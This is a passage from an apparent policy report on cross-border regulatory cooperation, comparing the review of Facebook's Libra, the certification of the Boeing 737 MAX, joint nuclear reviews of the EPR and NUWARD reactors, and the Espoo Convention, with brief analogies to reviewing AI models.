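The multi-currency coin would now be a fixed mix of the single-currency coins. A person in France could pay with a coin worth exactly one euro, which would interfere much less with European monetary policy than a new unit of money. OMFIF's *Libra reinvents itself* (2020) predicted that this would ease central banks' concerns.

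The association had good reason to flatter regulators while it was asking for a licence, so its account may overstate their influence. But it did give up features that had made Libra different from existing payment systems. An opinion article on CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, described the result as capitulation and Libra as having "lost its soul". The association and critics of the review agreed that the changes were large.

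The redesign did less for small economies. The association named the dollar, the euro, the pound and the Singapore dollar as examples of currencies that might get their own coin. The first three belong to G7 members. The new plan kept the multi-currency coin and recommended it as a stable option for countries without a coin of their own. The danger that the G7 group had described for currencies outside the basket therefore remained.

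The association did offer a remedy, which Gerard quotes in *Facebook's Libra*. If people in such a region began to abandon their currency, the association "could work with" the central bank to create a local coin. The association would have to act quickly, since a run can be over in days. Starting with the major currencies also made commercial sense, so the order doesn't prove that the G7 put its own interests first. Still, the countries with the strongest position in the review were among the first to benefit from it.

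### From Geneva to Washington

The association changed its name to Diem in December 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the Swiss application, which was at an "advanced stage", according to FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021). By then the project had shrunk to a single coin tied to the dollar, initially for users in the United States. Moving to the United States would bring the project under American regulators, as Swissinfo's *Facebook-backed digital currency project to leave Switzerland* notes.

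Diem never launched. In January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate, a Californian bank, for 182 million dollars, according to DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, blamed the federal regulators. Levey (2022), in *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, wrote that a senior American regulator had told the company Diem was the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that the regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

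The international review deserves much of the credit for the redesign. When Diem left Switzerland, Levey thanked FINMA and "more than two dozen" other authorities for their feedback, according to Expatica's *Facebook-backed digital currency project to leave Switzerland*. But there is no sign that the review stopped the launch. FINMA had not refused the licence, and economists at the bank ING (2019) observed that the G7 report left some room for a global coin.

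According to Levey, American opposition ended the project even though the regulators liked its design. They may have objected to the coin's size or Facebook's role, which a better reserve would not fix. However, Levey was defending a failed project and may have left out technical objections from the regulators. American opposition and the G7 report also overlapped as influences, because American officials had helped write the report.

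Political pressure on Libra began early. Finextra reports that Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe had already left when the G7 report came out, so the report cannot have driven them away. Skevington and Bacina write that partners had faced threats if they stayed. By January 2020 eight companies had left, according to AusPayNet (2020), an Australian payments industry body. Others were therefore already trying to stop Libra while a forum was trying to judge it on its design.

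### The case that review killed a useful product

Libra's supporters could point to real problems with existing payments. When Facebook announced Libra, 1.7 billion adults had no account for making payments, although more than a billion of them had a mobile phone. Sending money abroad was slow and expensive. In 2011 the G20, a larger group of major economies, had set a target of cutting the cost of sending money home from 10 per cent to 5 per cent within five years, but in 2019 the G7 group still listed high costs among the main failings of cross-border payments.

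The objection concerns savings as well as convenience, because a coin that holds its value could protect a family's savings from inflation. The G7 group itself accepted that such a coin might be more stable than the national currency in many countries. The central bank would see a harm in people abandoning its currency, even if they saw it as an escape. Most of the officials who reviewed Libra came from central banks, and migrants who send money home were not represented. Libra could have both helped and harmed the same country, unlike the release in the earlier invented example, which brought the affected country no benefit.

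People who move their savings into Libra early protect themselves, but those who wait may be left with a failed bank. A government has reason to prevent that even if everyone who leaves is acting sensibly. The reviewers could also reasonably ask for evidence that Libra would reach people without bank accounts, which nobody had before launch.

Later experience supports neither side completely. By August 2025 stablecoins were worth just under 290 billion dollars, nearly three-quarters more than a year earlier, according to the FSB (2025). They were still not widely used for ordinary payments, which makes Libra's promises look less certain, though Libra could have started with Facebook's users. Stopping one company also did little to protect small economies, because other issuers, mostly with coins backed by dollar assets, expanded without a comparable review.

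### Uneven rules since

The FSB meant its recommendations to apply to stablecoins from any issuer. It published a revised version in July 2023 and reviewed governments' progress two years later. Of the 29 jurisdictions in the review, which counts the EU as one, only five had final rules for stablecoins: the Bahamas, Bermuda, the EU, Hong Kong and Japan. Four more, including the United States and Britain, had proposed rules but not finished them. Six were discussing plans, among them Switzerland, whose regulator had led the examination of Libra. Three had partial rules. The other 11 had none, although two of them, China and Saudi Arabia, banned crypto activities altogether.

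Even the finished rules rarely matched the recommendations in full. Gaps were common in areas such as capital buffers and plans for winding up a failed issuer. The BIS attributes the uneven progress to differences in legal systems, institutional capacity and policy priorities. The FSB measured only whether governments had adopted rules, so the figures don't show how well those rules work.

Cooperation across borders was also weak. Authorities mostly relied on existing agreements for licensing and enforcement, and the FSB found no evidence that any of them adequately covered sharing information about threats to financial stability. The agreement authorities mentioned most often links securities regulators, so a central bank that oversees stablecoins may be unable to use it. Some authorities struggled to find out whom to contact in another country, and secrecy laws or fear of leaks hindered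 others.

Libra needed regulators' approval, and regulators got substantial changes to it within ten months. The general recommendations required each government to pass its own rules, often when no company was waiting for approval. India and South Africa both control how money moves across their borders, but in 2025 they did not yet require crypto firms to report transactions, so they could hardly measure the outflows that the G7 group had warned about six years earlier.

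## The Boeing 737 MAX: many regulators relying on one

For decades, aviation authorities have had a settled way of approving one product for many countries, which financial authorities lacked in 2019. The regulator in the manufacturer's country examines a new aircraft in depth, and regulators in other countries accept most of its findings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017, and regulators around the world followed. One MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

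### How countries approve a foreign aircraft

A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets an authority's safety rules. The manufacturer's country, known as the State of Design, issues the first one. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in June 2012 and received it nearly five years later.

An authority abroad then validates the certificate, which means deciding whether to accept the design for its own country. Repeating the whole examination would take years and a staff that few countries have, so governments sign agreements that limit the second review. Under the agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, each side concentrates on new or unusual features and on points where their rules differ, and accepts the other's findings on most of the rest. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, records the points it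 takes up in documents called certification review items.

Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA were also relying partly on Boeing. Like most aviation authorities, the FAA let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that about 1,500 people at Boeing did such work. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then handed them to Boeing's staff as well.

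The FAA also treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only what it had changed and whatever those changes affected. It did not have to reassess old parts that could affect a new one. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but Boeing did not have to reassess the sensors because it had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them.

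### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with thumb switches, but MCAS would start again if the sensor still gave a false reading. EASA's *AD 2021-0039* (2021) warns that the stabiliser could reach a position that pilots could not fully counter with the elevator, the part of the tail that the control column moves.

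Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests Boeing extended it to low speeds, and in 2016 raised the largest single movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing still considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise its safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C, although the aircraft entered service with Revision E.

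The function looked safer than it was because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move just over 1 degree in four seconds and about 2.4 degrees in nine. The review team cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond than the FAA's guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. The team could find no research that supported the guidance.

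The other assumption concerned the probability of failure. Boeing had to show that the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a failure by one in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so a system that failed once in 10,000 would pass. The team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and that Boeing should not have used it in the calculation.

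### What the FAA knew

The FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. But Boeing had spread the information across several documents and given it to groups within the agency that had little contact with each other. The safety analysis also reached the FAA too late to influence the design. In early 2016, around the time Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual. The FAA board that decided on pilot training therefore did not fully understand the function.

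In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. The settlement also records that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the extension. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, therefore went too far when he told the US Senate that Boeing never informed the FAA or anyone else that it had strengthened MCAS (*Statement of Michael Stumo*, 2020).

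### What Brazil and Europe had noticed

After the Ethiopian crash, Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, announced that it had identified MCAS as a difference from earlier 737s in an evaluation published in January 2018. It had requested training on the function, and airlines had to show evidence of that training before flying the aircraft in Brazil.

ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021), a revision of the 2018 document, supports this. Its table of differences, which Boeing proposed and ANAC validated, lists "Added MCAS" as a change that affected neither the way the aircraft flew nor the pilots' procedures. The entry specifies level B training, which a pilot can complete on a computer. The 2018 wording may have differed a little, and ANAC had an obvious reason in March 2019 to stress how careful it had been, but the two documents agree that Brazil wanted pilots to know about MCAS.

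Pilots trim an aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. According to Global News, an EASA certification document from February 2016 noted that above 230 knots with the flaps retracted, 737 MAX pilots might have to use a hand-turned wheel instead of the thumb switches. Reuters' *Regulators knew before crashes that 737 MAX trim control was confusing* explains that the FAA's own Transport Airplane Directorate doubted whether this met the rules, so the report that EASA had questioned the trim controls is only partly right. EASA accepted the arrangement because pilots would rarely need the wheel and their training would tell them when to use it. Reuters found that the flight manual did not list those situations.

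EASA made a more promising request when it recommended, in a certification review item, that Boeing submit its analysis of how failures in one system could spread to others. Boeing kept the analysis internal. The analysis might not have helped EASA anyway, because Boeing had not updated the part on angle-of-attack sensors after adding MCAS, but an engineer who knew about MCAS might have noticed that it was missing.

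### Why the findings changed nothing elsewhere

ANAC's entry told pilots about a new function and implied that it was harmless. EASA's document described the limits of a switch. To see the danger, a regulator would have had to connect the two documents and realise that MCAS could move the stabiliser so far that pilots might need the manual trim wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster. It would also have had to know that MCAS relied on one sensor and had become much stronger. There is no public evidence that any foreign regulator knew all this before the first crash. Like the hypothetical reviewers described earlier, who shared a dossier, these authorities got most of what they knew about MCAS from Boeing's file.

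Each country also handled its findings only through its own procedures. ANAC could require training at Gol, the only Brazilian airline that flew the MAX, but that requirement did not bind Indonesia or Ethiopia. Nobody was responsible for asking why Brazil listed a function that American training left out. Nuclear regulators in three countries had by then published a joint finding on the EPR reactor, but no group of aviation authorities did the same for the MAX.

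Other regulators continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, and other authorities largely followed. A month later the agency estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The second aircraft crashed 132 days after the first. The public learned of the estimate from a congressional committee, a year after the agency made it.

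The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that authorities outside an accident investigation rely on the State of Design "to act in their interest". Those authorities see little of the evidence, and the State of Design judges the risk by its own standards.

After the second crash, foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China acted on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The foreign regulators had always had this power, but after the first crash none had the information, or perhaps the confidence, to overrule the FAA.

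### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in spring 2019 to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates; none came from Ethiopia. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX.

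The team worked from about May to September and met three times, for four weeks in total. It questioned FAA and Boeing staff, spent two weeks on certification documents that Boeing held, and used Boeing's engineering simulator. The simulator did not reproduce the force that pilots need to turn the trim wheel. American export controls and international rules on the secrecy of accident investigations kept some information from the team. No one on the team had enough expertise to judge mechanics' training.

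The team's most important conclusion was that the FAA would probably have found the danger if it had looked properly. The team believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would likely have demanded a separate analysis of the new use of the stabiliser, which would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The team also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

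Yet the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules when they treated the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. Several of the 12 main recommendations therefore concern the rules. They would have the FAA assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew, and get involved early. Others would add specialists in how people use machines and have the agency share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after an accident.

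The team's members did not have to agree on the recommendations, so no country could block one it disliked. But the FAA chose the team's question and ruled out using the team to decide when the MAX could fly again. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators.

The team knew where to look because of the two crashes, so its success doesn't prove that it would have found the fault in 2016. The team itself reported that a better-informed FAA could probably have found it without foreign help. Foreign members made it harder for the agency to play down criticism of itself, and the team saw internal Boeing documents that validating authorities had not required.

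### Returning the MAX to service

EASA did not want to rely on the FAA again. According to Australian Aviation's *EASA states “pre-conditions” for Boeing 737 MAX’s return*, it would lift its ban only after approving Boeing's changes, completing its own design review and confirming that crews had adequate training. About 20 EASA experts examined more than 500 documents, and the agency asked for 70 test points in flight and in simulators. Aviation Today (2021) reports that EASA "started from scratch". The agency reassessed the original safety analysis and the assumptions about how fast crews react.

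By late 2019 EASA's concerns included the trim wheel, the angle-of-attack sensors, the training and the autopilot. A person familiar with the FAA's work told IndustryWeek that the FAA had been asking the same questions, so EASA may have found little that was new to the FAA.

ANAC, Brazil's aviation agency, says it assigned about 20 specialists to the 737 MAX from April 2019. In September 2020 the FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and ANAC jointly evaluated the new software, the checklists and the proposed training. With the new software, MCAS would compare readings from two sensors and activate only once for each high reading. All MAX pilots would have to train in a simulator.

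| Authority | Cleared the MAX | After the FAA | Main addition to the American conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 18 November 2020 | | |
| ANAC | 25 November 2020 | 1 week | None |
| Transport Canada | 18 January 2021 | 9 weeks | A procedure to silence a false stall warning |
| EASA | 27 January 2021 | 10 weeks | A way to silence a false stall warning, and limits on some high-precision approaches |

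The warning comes from a stick shaker, which rattles the control column. A faulty sensor can keep it going for a whole flight while the pilots try to work out what has gone wrong. EASA's *PAD No. 20-184* (2020) required coloured caps on the stick shaker's circuit breakers so that pilots could quickly find the right one and switch the device off.

ANAC adopted the FAA's directive, according to AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight*. But this was a different kind of reliance from that of 2017. ANAC's *Evaluation of Boeing 737 Max aircraft continues in Brazil* shows that the agency was still finishing its own validation on the day the FAA acted.

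The extra conditions look modest for ten weeks of delay. But EASA, Canada and Brazil had worked with the FAA and Boeing for 20 months, and some of their demands may have become part of the American conditions, though the table can't show how many. The pandemic also made the delay much cheaper, because airlines had parked many of their aircraft anyway.

China took far longer. It had been the first to ground the MAX, and it approved Boeing's changes only in December 2021.

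### Simulators, sales and trust

Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX cheaply. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. When the FAA worried that many small changes might together require more than level B training, Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to count cumulative effects. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA accepted this argument in January 2016. That August, a Boeing employee announced the approval of level B in an email included in the exhibits of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. A full account of MCAS could have put that approval at risk.

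Trade gave regulators mixed motives. The four authorities that jointly evaluated the redesign oversee the makers of most of the world's airliners and regional jets: Boeing, Airbus, Embraer, and Bombardier's former aircraft business. Each needs the others to accept its own manufacturers' products, so an authority that asks for a lot of extra evidence may face the same demands in return. EASA also had a possible motive to be strict, since Airbus competes with Boeing, but its concerns were so similar to the FAA's that favouritism seems unlikely to explain them. Indonesia and Ethiopia had no comparable industry and depended much more on other regulators' findings.

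Trust between regulators was also reasonable for most of this time. Over five years, fatal airliner crashes had averaged one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. If every country had repeated the FAA's work, most of the effort would have gone into aircraft with no comparable fault. But the foreign authorities had few ways to tell when the FAA's own review had not been thorough.

### Changes to the law and to European practice

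In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It also approves the individual employees who do certification work on its behalf. These rules help foreign regulators by improving the FAA review they rely on.

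A second law, passed in December 2022, required Boeing to fit existing MAX aircraft with an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way to shut off false stall warnings. EASA had pressed for the additional check, and both EASA and Canada had wanted crews to be able to silence the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. Their concerns led to changes in American aircraft about two years after the FAA had cleared the MAX without those features.

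The US–European agreement still rests on each side accepting most of the other's work. The clearest change is in how EASA uses it. In January 2021 EASA's head, Patrick Ky, said the agency would examine American projects more closely and make its own safety assessments. That month Boeing postponed its next large jet, the 777X, citing among its reasons a new estimate of what regulators worldwide would require.

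## The EPR reactor: three nuclear regulators reach a joint finding

Nuclear regulators rely on each other much less than aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX. When a power company wants to build a foreign-designed reactor, its own country's regulator examines the design before the plant can operate. Several regulators may therefore be examining the same reactor at once, and since 2006 they have had a standing forum for comparing their findings.

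In November 2009 the Finnish, French and British nuclear regulators jointly announced that the EPR, a French reactor, did not comply with a basic safety principle. No EPR was running yet, so the makers could still change the design, although construction in Finland and France was already well advanced.

### The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

The forum is the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), which grew out of talks in 2005 between the American, French and Finnish regulators about licensing the EPR. MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021* lists ten countries among the early members and 16 by 2017. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, runs the secretariat.

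Most of the work takes place in groups that each deal with one reactor design. A group can form when at least three countries are interested, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*. Six groups had formed by 2018, with specialist subgroups for particular systems.

When the members of a group agree on a technical question, they can publish a common position. Members had published 39 by 2021. But every regulator keeps full authority over its own licences. MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2023 to June 2024* (2026) explains that no regulator has to follow a common position, and that a regulator that wants to adopt one must do so through its country's normal procedures.

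Manufacturers are not members, but they attend some discussions. MDEP considers their help crucial on specific issues, though it found that regulators may talk less freely when manufacturers are present.

### Two systems that could fail together

The French company Areva designed the EPR. In 2009, one was under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland, one at Flamanville in France and two in China. Areva and the French power company EDF were also seeking British approval for the design.

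A nuclear plant has control systems for normal operation and safety systems that take over if something goes wrong. Since a safety system may have to make up for a failed control system, the same fault must not disable both. In the EPR, less important systems could send commands to the protection system, which shuts down the reactor. British practice is to let data flow only outwards from the protection system, so that a fault elsewhere cannot spread into it. The Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator at the time, describes the problem in its *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*.

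The EPR also relied on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000, which the same company had originally developed. EDF and Areva claimed that the first would fail only once in 100,000 times the plant needed it, and the second once in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a billion times. But if a shared fault disabled both once in a million times, they would fail together about a thousand times more often than the companies claimed, however reliable each was by itself.

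British assessors didn't believe the individual figures either. Under nuclear standards, nobody can normally claim better than one failure in 10,000 for a computer-based system. The advisory group to France's own regulator used the same limit.

### Who noticed first

Finland seems to have raised the matter first, although accounts of the date differ. According to The Independent, Jukka Laaksonen, head of the Finnish regulator STUK, wrote to Areva's chief executive that he had brought it up in spring 2008. Areva's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) mentions a Finnish request for more information in December 2008.

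Laaksonen's letter leaked to the press. He told Nuclear Engineering International that experts had talked for almost a year "without much progress", and that STUK still lacked documents showing how the systems were connected. He wanted to approve the overall architecture before looking at the details, and said Areva should have supplied the documents much earlier.

British assessors found the problem when they first looked at the architecture, at the start of a new stage of their review. EDF and Areva had submitted a safety report dated April 2008 for that stage. On 16 April 2009 the regulator formally raised the issue with the companies and warned that it might prevent approval.

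The home regulator, France's ASN, was the last of the three to raise it publicly. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* dates ASN's questions to October 2009. ASN may have known for longer, because it was still assessing this part of the design when others raised the issue. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, complained that ASN "remained very silent" that summer.

All three regulators depended heavily on the companies' documents, as foreign authorities had with the 737 MAX. But this time the flaw was visible in the file the British assessors received.

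### What the joint statement added

In ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, published on 2 November 2009, the three regulators wrote that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle". They had raised broadly similar issues in separate national reviews. EDF, the other power companies involved and Areva had already agreed to change the architecture, so the statement did not cause that decision.

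The three regulators belonged to an MDEP subgroup on the EPR's control systems, but they issued the statement in their own names. According to MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), the statement followed a meeting of ASN's advisory committee in France. The subgroup had been meeting since January 2008, before the earliest Finnish date, so a remark there may have alerted one of the regulators to the flaw. But the British report attributes the finding to the British regulator's own assessment. Its section on using foreign regulators' work lists only an American evaluation of Teleperm XS, which staff had not yet considered.

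The national reviews therefore probably found the flaw, and cooperation then made it harder for the companies to dismiss. For nearly a year, Areva had given Finland little of what it asked for. Once Britain and France raised the same objection, Areva could hardly blame it on one difficult regulator. The company still tried to play down the finding, saying that nobody had questioned the EPR's safety and that it was adapting the design "to meet local standards".

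The British regulator also benefited from knowing what the companies offered elsewhere. It pointed out that Olkiluoto was getting a hardware-based backup system instead of a software-based one, and that the American version of the EPR had displays of the highest safety class. EDF and Areva would have struggled to argue that such equipment was impractical in Britain. A regulator can learn this without a forum, but regular meetings make it easier.

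Each country began its review thinking that the EPR was a standard design. When the regulators compared their files at the meetings, they also realised that they were looking at different versions, which no single regulator could have discovered.

### How each country changed the design

The British changes are the best documented. The companies agreed that the protection system would normally send data to less important systems but not receive data from them, and that they would justify any exception. They added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class, and a backup that used no computers. They also reduced their claims for the two platforms.

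| System | Original claim: fails once in | Revised claim: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 100,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10,000 demands | 100 demands |
| Backup without computers | not in the design | 1,000 demands |

The revised figures still multiply to one failure in a billion, but the result now depends less on software. A software fault that disabled both platforms would leave the backup working. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over the British review, accepted that these changes addressed the main concerns, but it wanted other points resolved before it would approve the design.

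Olkiluoto was to have its own backup system without software. STUK approved the overall architecture only in April 2014, about six years after Laaksonen, by his account, first raised the problem. By then the project was about seven years late (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*), though it had other problems too. STUK still asked for more evidence that the digital and backup systems were independent (World Nuclear News, *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*).

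The joint statement records only a general agreement to change Flamanville's architecture. Britain first received a control design identical to Flamanville's, so the two plants started with the same weaknesses. The regulators expected the solutions to be similar but not necessarily identical.

In 2020 MDEP still listed differences between the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions of the EPR. These included the backups, which commands take priority, how each country ranks systems by importance to safety, and how far it trusts digital equipment. Some differences came from national rules, and others from customers' preferences and designers' choices. Every EPR had some kind of backup, but the regulators warned that adding one doesn't always make a plant safer. Most faults that disable several systems at once come from mistakes in maintenance or calibration, and another system gives staff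 more to maintain.

China and Sweden joined the original three countries in supporting the 2020 position, and India did not object. China was building EPRs but had not signed the 2009 statement.

### The joint early review of NUWARD

With the EPR, the regulators compared problems after each had begun its own review. From 2022, the French, Finnish and Czech regulators tried reviewing a design together before any of them had received a licence application. They chose NUWARD, a small reactor that EDF was developing. Energy companies in all three countries were interested in building it.

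The first phase covered six topics: safety goals, the accidents the design must withstand, cooling that works without pumps or operators, computer models, two reactors in one building, and calculations of accident risk. SÚJB's *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review Pilot Phase Closure Report* (2023) describes the procedure. EDF sent documents at least a month before meeting the regulators, and they sent questions at least a week before the meeting. About a month after it, the regulators compared their conclusions without EDF. They then wrote a joint summary of their shared and individual views and answered EDF's comments on it.

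| Phase | Period | Regulators | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2022 to June 2023 | Czech Republic, Finland, France | 6 |
| 2 | November 2023 to December 2025 | Also the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden | 4 |
| 3 | Launched in 2026, conclusions due by the end of the year | Also Belgium and Italy | 3 |

The second phase covered topics including containment and the electrical and control systems. The new members also had to catch up on the first six topics. Midway through, EDF's subsidiary decided to change some of the main ideas behind the reactor. The regulators kept reviewing the old version. They say their comments supported the decision to redesign it and will guide the new version.

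### Where the regulators disagreed

The sharpest disagreement in the first phase was over spare equipment. If one pump is enough to cool a reactor, Finland's rule for certain systems requires three, so that the plant can lose two. France and the Czech Republic may accept two if the designer can justify it. Meeting the Finnish rule could have required quite significant changes to NUWARD, and STUK, the Finnish regulator, was seriously considering changing the rule instead.

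The larger group found further differences, according to ASNR's *NUWARD Joint Early Review* (2025). (ASN became ASNR after merging with France's nuclear safety institute.) The Netherlands requires an estimate of an accident's effects on people and the environment outside the plant, while the others require estimates only of damage to the reactor and the release of radioactive material. Poland wants designers to consider fuel melting in the storage pool, whereas the other five want the design to make it practically impossible. All six require two barriers on certain pipes that leave the containment building, but they disagreed on whether a one-way valve counts as a barrier.

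None of these requirements contradicted each other, so a single design could in principle satisfy all six countries. Most differences came from guidance and how regulators interpreted it. The regulators could not tell which differences would force a design change, and had to ask the developer.

The public results mostly cover differences between national rules, with little on faults in the reactor, partly because EDF asked the regulators to keep their detailed summaries confidential. Outsiders can't check whether the group noticed a danger that France alone would have missed.

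### What the regulators learned, and what it cost

The regulators said the review was worth the effort. They could speak more openly because their conclusions were not binding, and EDF heard about problems while it could still change the design fairly easily. The Czech, Finnish and French regulators all drew on the review when reconsidering their own rules or procedures. But they were judging their own project, and some of their questions went unanswered because the design was unfinished.

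The pilot needed about ten Czech experts, who found the workload heavier than expected. It also needed six Finnish experts, plus a couple more to help check the summaries. France sent one to three regulators to most meetings, along with the chair and specialists from its safety institute. The joint review took more French staff than a national review would have. Writing the summaries and answering EDF's questions about them took the most time.

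Doubling the membership made this harder. The group held fewer meetings, worked more by email and postponed some deadlines. Each regulator needed its own version of a confidentiality agreement because national laws on public information differ. The members could not openly discuss how the reactor would survive an aircraft crash because much of the information was too sensitive.

The pilot covered six topics in a year, faster than planned, but EDF had to submit its documents a month before each technical meeting. An American agency with 30 days to examine an AI model would run out of time at about the time these regulators first met the developer. Regulators may be able to save work by starting from one country's assessment. World Nuclear News' *International safety assessments of Finnish, French SMRs* reports that five regulators, including Ukraine's, used STUK's earlier work to review the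 LDR-50, a Finnish heating reactor. That review began in October 2025, and STUK published the summary the following July. *Finland's Regulator Publishes Joint Early Review Of Steady Energy Small Modular Reactor* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the group found no fundamental obstacle to the design.

A permanent forum can still lose members. Canada and the United States left the EPR subgroup when their national reviews stopped, and MDEP found that the biggest obstacle to taking part was "other regulatory work of higher priority". MDEP closed the EPR group in 2021. By mid-2024 its only remaining members were the regulators of Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye, none of which had signed the 2009 statement.

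MDEP is meant for countries that are building new reactors or have firm plans to, so a country that wants no reactor of its own is not a member, even if an accident at a neighbour's plant could harm it.

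## The Espoo Convention: consulting neighbours before a project is approved

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty covering much of Europe, requires a government considering a large project, such as a nuclear reactor, to consult any other member country that the project is likely to harm. That country has a right to comment before the government approves the project, even if it wants no such project of its own. The convention took effect in 1997, and 44 countries and the EU had joined by 2014.

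Neighbouring countries can't block the project. They join the process only if the home country thinks harm abroad is likely, or if they find out about the project themselves and object.

### From the first notice to the decision

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, runs the Espoo Convention's secretariat. The treaty's text, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (UNECE, 2015), lists 17 kinds of project, including nuclear reactors, large dams, oil refineries, and waterways for vessels of more than 1,350 tonnes. Countries can agree to treat other projects as if they were listed.

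A listed project triggers the procedure only if it is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact". The home country must then notify any country it thinks may be affected, no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project and the pending decision, includes any available information on effects abroad, and sets a reasonable time for a reply. If the neighbour declines to take part or doesn't answer in time, the home country can continue under its own law.

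If the neighbour takes part, the home country can ask it for information about the environment on its side of the border. The assessment document must describe the project's likely effects, ways to reduce them and, where appropriate, alternatives to the project, including not going ahead with it. It must also set out the assumptions behind its predictions and the gaps in knowledge that its writers encountered. Outside reviewers rarely get such a list. It would help them decide what to examine themselves, though it can only include gaps that somebody noticed.

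The neighbour's authorities and the people in the areas at risk receive the document and can comment on it. The home country must give those people an opportunity to comment equivalent to its own public's. The two governments then agree on a time limit for talks and discuss the project. They can consider alternatives, safeguards and monitoring at the home country's expense. Unlike the EU's standstill procedure for draft technical rules, the convention sets no fixed waiting period.

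The home country must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the discussions in its final decision, and send the neighbour its reasons. If either country learns of a serious new effect before work begins, it must tell the other, which can ask for talks on revising the decision.

A country can take account of an objection without accepting it. *Selected Problems of Implementation of the Espoo Convention in Ukraine* (Rachynska, 2014) reports that the convention's Implementation Committee, whose eight members examine possible breaches, has confirmed that a country may go ahead once it has completed the procedure. In the earlier invented example, the home country could therefore still leave out the safeguard that would cost it 2. It would have to explain this in writing to the country that bears the harm, and might change its mind to avoid the embarrassment.

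The convention has two limits that would matter for AI. Governments can withhold trade secrets and information that affects national security. The definition of a cross-border impact also leaves out effects that are exclusively global, so a treaty that copied it might not cover a harm that a model caused everywhere at once.

### Settling a disagreement about harm

A country that expects harm from a listed project but has received no notice can demand information and talks. If the two governments still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can send the question to an inquiry commission.

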